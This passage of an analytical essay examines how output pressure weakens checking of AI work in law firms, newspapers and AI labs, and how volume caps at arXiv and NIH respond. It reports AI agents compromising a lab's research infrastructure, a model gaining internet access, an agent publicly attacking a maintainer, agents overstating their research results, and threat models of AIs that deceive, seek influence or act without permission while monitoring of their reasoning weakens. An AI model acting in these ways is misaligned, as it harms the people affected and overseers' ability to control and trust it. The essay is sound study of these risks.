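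There are also signs that penalties are a weak deterrent. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample were involved in more than one case, and one of them in four within 30 days. Charlotin notes that the court in a December 2025 Mississippi case identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had admitted to misusing AI, even though the lawyers had attended training. Oregon's Court of Appeals dealt with three more cases of invented law in the five months after it published its penalty amounts, although some of those lawyers may have filed their briefs before the amounts were published.

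Courts also seem to fine people less often. By Langham's figures, 97 of 524 US decisions in 2025 (19%) included a fine, compared with 58 of 668 in 2026 (9%). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. The mix of lawyers and self-represented people hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 decisions were orders asking a lawyer to explain, and fines may have followed. But if the drop is real, the chance of a fine roughly halved just as these cases became common, which would weaken the deterrent for anyone following the decisions.

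To separate these causes, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of briefs from each year, as Zhao and colleagues did for scientific papers. That would measure how often lawyers cite invented cases, whether or not a judge noticed. Comparing Oregon with similar states before and after *Ringo* would then show whether a fixed penalty per invented citation changes that rate.

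### A firm that had the rules

Large law firms can no longer credibly claim ignorance of AI's risks. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, advises OpenAI on using AI safely. In April 2026, the firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counted roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including corrections to quotations that weren't in the cited cases. Some of the errors were ordinary human mistakes.

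Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion containing AI errors despite having rules meant to prevent them. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks whether they have done so. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, wrote that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that a separate review of citations had also missed the errors. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Earlier in the year, Boies Schiller lawyers had apologised for failing to catch a co-counsel's AI errors.

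Haste may have played a part, since an emergency motion leaves little time, but so may trust in a colleague's draft. Two rounds of review also protect less than they seem to if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose each reviewer normally misses one error in ten. If they work independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer skims because she assumes the first was thorough, and misses half the errors, five in a hundred will get through.

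A training record shows that a lawyer has heard the rule, but it doesn't show whether anyone opened the cited cases before a particular motion was filed. Even knowing the rule well may not help much. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with invented quotations. When he learned of the problem, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the brief said about the cases. His firm had rules on AI and had trained over 200 people. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

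Huang and colleagues' model suggests that firms would do better to make their checks visible. The Texas lawyer with the dictation phone now does this. Staff who help him draft a document must give him a printout of every case it cites, with the relevant passage marked.

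## What has pressure for output done to checking in newsrooms?

Newspapers rely on their own editors to catch errors before stories run, and many papers have fewer editors than they used to. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, describe regional papers that have lost advertising to the internet and reduced their staff so far that those who remain have to cut corners. News websites also compete to publish first, because a late story may get few clicks. Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, mentions a steep fall in traffic linked to Google's AI summaries, which paraphrase news instead of sending readers to it.

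Newspapers can save money by buying material from a syndicate, a company that sells the same comics, columns and features to many papers. The website Defector describes an unspoken agreement that such material meets roughly the same standards as the newsroom's own. This is efficient if the syndicate checks its material, because it can spend ten hours checking a supplement once instead of 20 newspapers each spending ten hours on it. But if the syndicate doesn't check, every customer prints its errors.

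### A reading list of invented books

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". It recommended 15 books by well-known authors, but only five of the books existed, according to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The guide also quoted someone described as a Cornell University food anthropologist, who doesn't work there and may not exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer had published the guide three days earlier.

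Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, wrote much of it for King Features, a syndicate owned by the publisher Hearst. He had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and didn't check them. He told Beres and Warzel that King apparently accepted his first draft without substantive changes. King said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at King was responsible for editing his work.

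Nobody at the Sun-Times checked the guide either. A spokesman for its owner, the nonprofit Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had historically not reviewed King's inserts. Because the inserts came from a newspaper publisher, he said, the company "falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The Inquirer's newsroom did not edit the guide, although the paper's name was on the cover. Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, doesn't really blame the editors at either paper and thinks King should have edited the guide thoroughly.

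Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the paper's circulation department, rather than its newsroom, had made the deal with King to save money. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, wrote in her apology that she had quickly approved keeping the inserts when she took over in 2024. Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes her reasoning: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." Telander had taken a buyout from the paper a month before the guide appeared, as had almost a fifth of its staff.

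Buscaglia was short of time as well. He freelanced late at night, after a day job, and said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. "If people want all this content, they know that I can't write 48 stories," he told Beres and Warzel. His pay from King isn't public. But a freelancer who needs to earn $30 an hour can spend only half an hour on a $15 piece, and looking up 15 books at a minute each would take half that time.

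In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), Buscaglia says he put the package together in February. King and its customers therefore had about three months to look up the titles, so a tight deadline doesn't explain why nobody else checked. The Sun-Times had never done this check, even long before AI and the recent buyouts, so AI did not cause the paper to drop it. Competition and falling revenue may explain why the paper bought inserts.

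AI made the lack of checking more dangerous. Someone who compiles a reading list by hand has to find the books first, so the research includes much of the checking. A tired freelancer might get a plot or a date wrong, but would be unlikely to list ten nonexistent novels by accident. The papers had been relying on this safeguard without having to think about it.

Readers ended up doing the checking. A book blogger pointed out the fake titles on 19 May, and a reference librarian told 404 Media that library patrons kept asking for them over the summer. King dropped Buscaglia. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the edition, according to the statement reproduced in Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap*. The paper now labels licensed material and has newsroom editors and a standards team review it, which reduces the savings that made the inserts attractive.

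### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

Ars Technica, a technology news site, had a written AI policy and years of experience covering AI's mistakes. On 13 February 2026, it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular open-source software. Shambaugh had rejected code from what he believed was an AI agent, which then seemingly published an attack on him. The article attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written.

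Shambaugh pointed this out, and Ars withdrew the article the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the fabricated quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no others.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took full responsibility. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. He tried to extract exact quotations from the blog with an experimental AI tool, and when it failed, he asked ChatGPT why. In the process, he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and mistook it for the original. He said that people wrote the article itself and that his co-author had no part in the error. Neither 404 Media nor Dupré reports whether an editor compared the quotations with the blog. Ars had fired Edwards by the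 end of February.

He could have found the mistake in seconds by searching the blog for one of the sentences, so it is hard to believe that he weighed the effort of checking and decided against it, as the worker in Huang and colleagues' model does. He seems not to have realised that there was anything to check. He is more like one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who might not notice when really busy that they had stopped paying attention.

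Competition may have contributed. The story had gone viral, and Shambaugh wrote in a passage quoted by Techdirt that he had talked to several reporters but that Ars had not contacted him. Sending him the quotations would have exposed the error but delayed the article. Edwards said he was rushing to finish and should have taken a sick day. He didn't mention rivals, a quota or an order from his manager. Like the lawyers who explained themselves to judges, he had a reason to stress his illness. He also still worked for Ars at the time, so he had a reason not to mention any pressure from his employer.

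Both writers received much harsher penalties than most lawyers who cite invented cases. Edwards was also likely to be caught, because people tend to read articles about themselves. If severe penalties and quick detection don't prevent such mistakes, even harsher penalties probably won't help much. Requiring someone else to find each quotation in its source before publication would be more likely to work, as long as that person actually looks.

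### How much newspaper text is AI-generated?

Two embarrassing cases can't show how common unchecked AI output is. The best data come from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, 9.1% in total.

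The detector seems to produce few false alarms. Its maker reports that it wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, and an outside test found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tried it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. If it wrongly flagged news articles at that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 it flagged would be false alarms.

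Several of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so a comparison with a rival detector, GPTZero, is useful. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of a sample that Pangram had classed as human and 78.4% of a sample it had classed as AI-generated. Even if GPTZero was right wherever the two differed, AI text is common in newspapers. The figure for the share of AI text is more than a year old, and the true share is probably higher now.

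Newspapers almost never told readers about this use. Russell and colleagues looked at 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers.

A detector doesn't show whether anyone checked the text, so Russell and colleagues also looked for false claims in 100 articles classed as AI-generated and 100 classed as human-written. They found at least one false claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. These 41 articles are the audit's best evidence of unchecked output, because an editor who checked them properly should have caught the errors.

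If the two samples are typical, about 2% of all the newspaper articles were AI-generated and contained a false claim, and about 4.5% were human-written and contained one. People would still have written most of the articles with errors, because they wrote most articles. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a newspaper with too few editors may both use more AI and let more errors through, whoever wrote the text.

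### Poverty or competition?

AI use was much more common at smaller papers. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. Russell and colleagues note that many local papers operate in "news deserts", places with little or no credible reporting. Such a paper may have no local rival, so a staff shortage seems to explain its AI use better than competition with other newsrooms does. But it still competes with websites and social media for advertising, which is one reason it is short of staff.

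AI use also varies a lot by owner. The detector flagged more than 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and less than 1% at those owned by Hearst. Local papers everywhere have lost advertising, so differences this large suggest that owners have some choice about using AI. Hearst apparently kept AI out of its own newsrooms, but its subsidiary King Features sold other papers a supplement full of AI output.

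At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Most of the writers flagged were occasional contributors, including politicians and chief executives, while veteran columnists hardly ever used AI. Occasional contributors have no story quota, so convenience is a more likely reason than pressure for output. They may also know less about a newspaper's rules.

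Poor training can have the same effect. After an incident involving a Wisconsin journalist's use of AI, Tomás Dodds, a journalism professor, said it was easy to blame the reporter but that the organisation had "no clear guidelines, no clear structures and no training", according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*. He may be right about that organisation, but Ars Technica, King Features and the Inquirer all had rules against what happened in their own cases.

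### More stories per editor

If competition for output is the problem, a newsroom's output targets should matter more than its AI policy. Buscaglia's remark about 48 stories suggests that publishers expected a lot from him, but it isn't evidence of a formal quota, and Edwards didn't describe one either. To show that output targets reduce checking, one would want to compare the number of corrections a newsroom made before and after it raised the number of stories it expected from each reporter.

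Some publishers advertise large gains from AI. The chief executive of The Independent, a British news site, says its in-house AI tools have made editors six times more productive (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*). This refers to economic productivity, which could mean revenue rather than stories. If it meant stories, an editor who used to handle five in an eight-hour day would now handle 30, and the average time for each would fall from 96 minutes to 16. The same article describes a more reassuring use of AI at Reach, another British publisher, where a tool found a local story on page 33 of a planning document. A reporter can check such a tip by reading the page.

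A newsroom can produce many AI-assisted stories and still check them. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. At five minutes each, 200 checks take about 17 hours, which two or three people could manage in a day. At half an hour each, they take 100 hours and need a dozen people. Trattner argues that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. Birch's staff, by contrast, had not picked the sources and needed five days to trace them. A newsroom that uses AI to polish its reporters' own stories can therefore check far more of them than one that asks AI to do the reporting.

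AlaskaNews.com is at the other extreme. It uses AI agents to turn public documents, videos and announcements into news stories. Chua (2026), in *Judgment Call*, reports that the site publishes most of these stories automatically, although people review some. A local paper that checks everything could never publish as many stories, but it has to try only if readers and advertisers treat the two as substitutes.

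Editors know that checking is under strain. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (August 2026) describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure" and asks 20 media managers how they are changing their workflows and output in response.

### Do readers reward careful publishers?

Hearst is asking journalists for fewer articles, and The Telegraph has cut back its newsletters to focus on quality, according to *Hearst starts with 'why' as journalists asked to produce fewer articles* (Tobitt, 2026). These decisions suggest that at least large companies with established brands don't have to match their rivals' volume. The publishers appear to expect that producing less will benefit them, but testing this would require comparing their subscriptions and revenue with those of similar publishers that kept up their output.

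Readers say they care whether AI writes their news. In one survey cited by Russell and colleagues, 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it. In another, only 19% of respondents were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30% with news written partly by AI. When the Sun-Times printed the invented books, one subscriber asked on Reddit what the point was of paying for a paper with "AI slop" in it.

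But readers rarely recognise AI text without help, and experiments have found that they trust an article less when it carries an AI label. A publisher that checks and labels its AI-assisted stories may therefore lose more trust than one that does neither and isn't caught. This gives publishers a reason not to disclose AI use, which may help explain why only seven of the 200 flagged articles disclosed it.

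A publisher could try to win trust by promising not to use AI at all. The New York Post and The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, have public policies that prohibit it. But readers can't easily verify such a promise, and sometimes the publisher can't either. The Inquirer and the syndicate that sold it the "Heat Index" guide had both banned AI-produced content before the guide ran.

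## Are AI developers under the same pressure, and where could it lead?

AI developers also use AI for their own work. If they rely on output that nobody has checked, an error can end up in a model that millions of people use. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published figures on how much work they delegate to AI, but most of these figures don't measure how much of that work is checked.

### How much developers delegate

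AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google said its developers reviewed this code. In October 2026, its AI lab, Google DeepMind, said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

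People are still closely involved, but steering an agent is different from checking its work. A developer can correct an agent three times and then merge its code unread, or carefully review a change that the agent made without any help.

Google DeepMind's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. Things may have changed in that month, but a safety report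 is also more reassuring if AI hasn't sped up research, while an interview is a chance to impress customers and investors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the company's AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that research staff worked. By October, the average was 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Even a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking would then have only about 84 minutes for each eight hours of agent work. That may be plenty if the agent mostly watched an experiment run, but probably not if it was writing code.

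The agents still fail often enough to need checking. In October, they completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model). Some of OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop".

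AI can also be a poor judge of its own research. Owen and Bye (2026) make this point in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They tested whether agents could find an improvement as good as a training method that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best result achieved 15% of that method's gain.

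Even so, developers partly rely on AI to measure how well AI works. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

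OpenAI has published AI work that contained serious errors. The day after releasing a set of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Anyone could look for mistakes in those manuscripts, but far fewer people can read the code that a company uses to train its next model.

### Pressure from rivals

AI developers worry about their competitors. The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated* cites a Bloomberg report that people inside Google were concerned about rivals, especially Anthropic, gaining ground in AI coding tools. In late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI declared a "code red" and told employees to drop everything and improve ChatGPT. Schmitter (2025), in *OpenAI Declared Code Red. That's Everybody's Problem*, writes that OpenAI then rushed out its next model despite known risks. That would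 be a direct example of competition reducing checks, but the article is an opinion piece, which is weak evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI had released a new GPT-6 model three days earlier. A developer that knows the risk and carries on is more like Birch than like a firm that blindly trusts its tools. But a developer with no rivals would also want faster research, so heavy use of AI doesn't by itself show competitive pressure.

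Competition also limits how much outsiders can check. The research institute METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) using private data that Anthropic shared, which let METR check Anthropic's claims. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody else can check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

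The redactions matter because the result is close to a line Anthropic had drawn for itself. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

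### Pauses and delays

Developers have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. It also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the release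 of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making AI systems more capable.

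The 14-day wait comes closest to addressing unchecked AI work, because it gives staff time to examine a model before they build on what it produces. It doesn't ensure that they check each piece of work the model produces later. Some flaws, such as a subtle error in training code that only shows up in the next model's behavior, may also take longer than two weeks to find.

When one developer pauses, it delays dangerous capabilities by no more than its lead. Suppose the leading developer is *m* weeks ahead of the next one and pauses for *d* weeks while everyone else continues. The first model with a given capability then arrives later by *d* or *m* weeks, whichever is smaller. A six-week pause delays the capability by six weeks if the lead is eight weeks, but by only one week if the lead is one week, because a rival then gets there first. A pause by a developer that isn't in the lead causes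 no delay.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). The estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but a small effect is plausible because rivals keep training and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

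A restriction can have little effect on total activity even inside one company. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training runs OpenAI analyzed. But researchers used 17.2% more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total computing power across those runs fell by only about 2%.

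A developer can still gain a lot by pausing. It can fix a security hole or finish an evaluation before more work depends on the result. Pausing also tests the claim that no company can slow down and stay competitive, because others can see whether customers leave. But one firm's pause can't make rivals check their own work. It also doesn't remove the last of Dasdan's five conditions for a trap, which is that competitors have no way to enforce an agreement.

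### From delegation to loss of control

Some researchers fear that the same process could eventually leave people unable to correct AI systems at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisations that delegate more to AI produce more, or at lower cost.
2. Organisations that insist on checking fall behind, so they either copy the others or shrink.
3. People who no longer do the work lose the skill and information they need to judge it.
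4. Other organisations come to depend on the AI's work, so taking it back becomes very costly.
5. In the end, people can neither tell whether the systems serve them nor do without them.

OpenAI shows small, early signs of the third and fourth steps. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI could easily restart them. A more serious problem is that researchers may be losing one of their ways to monitor models, which is to read the reasoning the models write out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports Pachocki as saying that the ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing".

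The best-known versions of the argument differ on why people would lose control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, emphasises measurement in *What failure looks like* (2019), arguing that AI helps us more with goals we can measure than with goals we can't. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime, for instance, could get a system that makes crimes harder to report. Christiano expects life to improve for a while, with no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He also expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

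Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them. If society depended on many such systems, a crisis could make them fail together, and people might be unable to recover.

The evidence on unchecked work best supports the claim about measurement. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers often trusted defective code because it passed its tests. They could still have found the defects by looking harder, but Christiano claims that eventually people won't be able to find such problems even that way.

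In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition shapes AI systems much as evolution shapes animals. AI systems differ, developers copy features of the successful ones, and some features make a system more likely to spread. If systems that deceive people or gain power do better, they become common, even if nobody wants them to.

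Suppose that 1% of AI agents in use act without asking permission and the other 99% ask first. If the ratio of agents that don't ask to agents that do rises by 10% with each new generation, those that don't ask become the majority after 49 generations. Even a small advantage is therefore enough if it lasts. But their share shrinks in the same way if customers or developers reject them. OpenAI rejected a badly behaved model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although developers can only screen out behavior that their tests detect.

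*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over society as AI replaces their work. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers, so both have a reason to care what people want. That reason weakens if AI takes over enough of this work. Even if people keep the right to vote, wealth that no longer depends on them can shape politics and culture.

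Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems did what their owners asked and somebody checked every output. A company that replaces its staff with a well-tested system needs people less, however accurate the system is. Better checking would therefore help much more against the dangers that Christiano and Hendrycks describe than against gradual disempowerment. There is also the least evidence for gradual disempowerment. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' pay, although their data end in 2024 and the argument is about much more capable systems.

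### Why ordinary brakes might hold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve within months, but organisations need much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them.

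They also argue that races to cut safety are an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed at the expense of safety because others bore much of the cost of accidents. Regulation made companies bear more of that cost, so neglecting safety stopped being an advantage. In the contest between Alder and Birch, the equivalent is raising the expected loss from errors above 5, which leads both firms to check.

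Failure can also be expensive without new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, offers some support for this view. It had moved fast, but California suspended its permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

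People also don't have to read everything an AI system produces to stay in control. Engineers can limit what a system may access, monitor it, test it regularly and build in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to make up a growing share of human work. OpenAI's halt system is an example. At the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, people did move from coding to review.

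This reply is most convincing where the harm is visible and somebody can penalize the company, and less convincing for errors that people discover late or never. Most of the fabricated citations by lawyers in Vaquill's count brought no fine, and publishers took no action on most papers with invented references. Regulation can also arrive late. The US Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, but boilers kept exploding, and it passed a stricter one in 1852.

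The reply also applies less well inside AI companies. A hospital has to consider patients, insurers and regulators before it adopts a new system, but an AI lab can use its latest model for research the day it is ready, though Anthropic now chooses to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that faster coding doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and DeepMind's October report supports this. METR's finding at Anthropic is evidence against it, but covers only well-defined tasks.

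### What would settle it

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a similar disagreement about AI research. Some observers think full automation will come and make AI harder to understand and control, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both views are consistent with AI writing most of the code at a large developer. The following observations would do more to show which view is right.

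| What to observe | Evidence for gradual loss of control | Evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| After a serious failure | Companies soon delegate as much as before, with no better checks | Companies delegate less or check more, and keep doing so |
| Companies that check carefully | They lose business even where errors are costly | They keep or gain business once errors come to light |
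| When the AI is off | Staff can no longer do the work or judge it | Staff work more slowly but manage |
| As AI replaces workers | Governments and companies respond less to people | People keep their influence through votes, laws and spending |

OpenAI's response to its incidents so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the company stopped work, added controls and accepted slower releases. But a few months is too short to know whether OpenAI will keep the controls if a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's delay could also be informative, whether or not the company loses customers because of it.

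Companies could test whether staff can manage without AI by switching it off for one team for a week and comparing its work with other teams' work. Staff might decline to take part, as many developers did when METR tried to compare work with and without AI. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. Both groups clearly value AI highly, but neither result shows that they could no longer work without it.

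## Can limits, fees and shared rules stop the cascade?

A newspaper that publishes less, or an AI developer that delays a model, has to hope its rivals won't take advantage. A rule that binds everyone can remove that worry. In the contest between Alder and Birch, each firm gained 2 by skipping its checks. A client or regulator could remove that gain by making the extra report worthless, by charging for it, or by assuring each firm that the other will check too. Research funders, publishers and open-source projects have tried all three, mostly since 2025.

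### Limits on volume

Suppose the client accepts only one report from each firm. The two firms then split the work whether or not they check, and a firm that skips its checks gets 2 instead of 5 because of its errors, so both check. But if the client accepts two reports from each firm, the limit has no effect. A limit works only if it is close to what a careful person could produce.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, accepts at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. The limit took effect on 25 September 2025 and covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH (2025) wrote that AI had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

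The limit of six applications affects few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six. Suppose, as an invented example, that 13 of 1,000 applicants submit ten applications each and the rest average one and a half. The limit would remove 52 of about 1,600 applications, or roughly 3%. It prevents one person from submitting 40 applications, but someone with time for one careful application can still submit five careless ones as well.

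Labs may also find ways around the limit. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that an application counts only towards the limits of the people it names as lead investigators. A professor who has used up her six applications could put a colleague in charge of the next one on paper.

NIH has also proposed limiting how many of its research grants one person can hold at once. Someone who already had the maximum would gain nothing by applying again. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that most supporters wanted a maximum of two or three grants, while half of the opponents wanted no cap. Even supporters worried that labs would evade the cap by reassigning the lead role.

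CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, also introduced a limit of 25 submissions per author for 2025. Hardly anyone could carefully check 25 papers for one deadline, so this limit also affects only extreme cases.

The preprint site arXiv has gone further, adding four restrictions in about a year:

| When | What arXiv requires |
|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first |
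| January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field |
| May 2026 | Authors who clearly didn't check AI output face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and using up the volunteer moderators' time, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the October limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

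The limit did not reduce total submissions in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge a trend, and some authors may not have known about the limit.

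Still, a large drop in submissions was unlikely. A limit of two papers a month allows 16 in eight months, but by Nee and colleagues' count, fewer than one in 200 active mathematics authors posted even ten in the first eight months of 2026. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to whoever submits a paper, so large teams can take turns. The limit is meant to stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time, so shorter waiting times would be a better sign of success than fewer submissions.

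Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has let its volunteers' available time decide how much science becomes public, even though AI now lets people get from a question to a result in days. The limit does treat a researcher with three excellent papers in October the same as one with three bad ones. Avasthi also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. This is harsh on someone whose good paper a moderator wrongly rejects, but it gives authors a reason to check their work, because a careless paper may take the place of a better one.

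### Fees for submitting

A limit allows everyone the same number of papers, whereas a fee lets people submit as many as they are willing to pay for. In Achim's model of peer review, it matters a great deal what a journal charges for.

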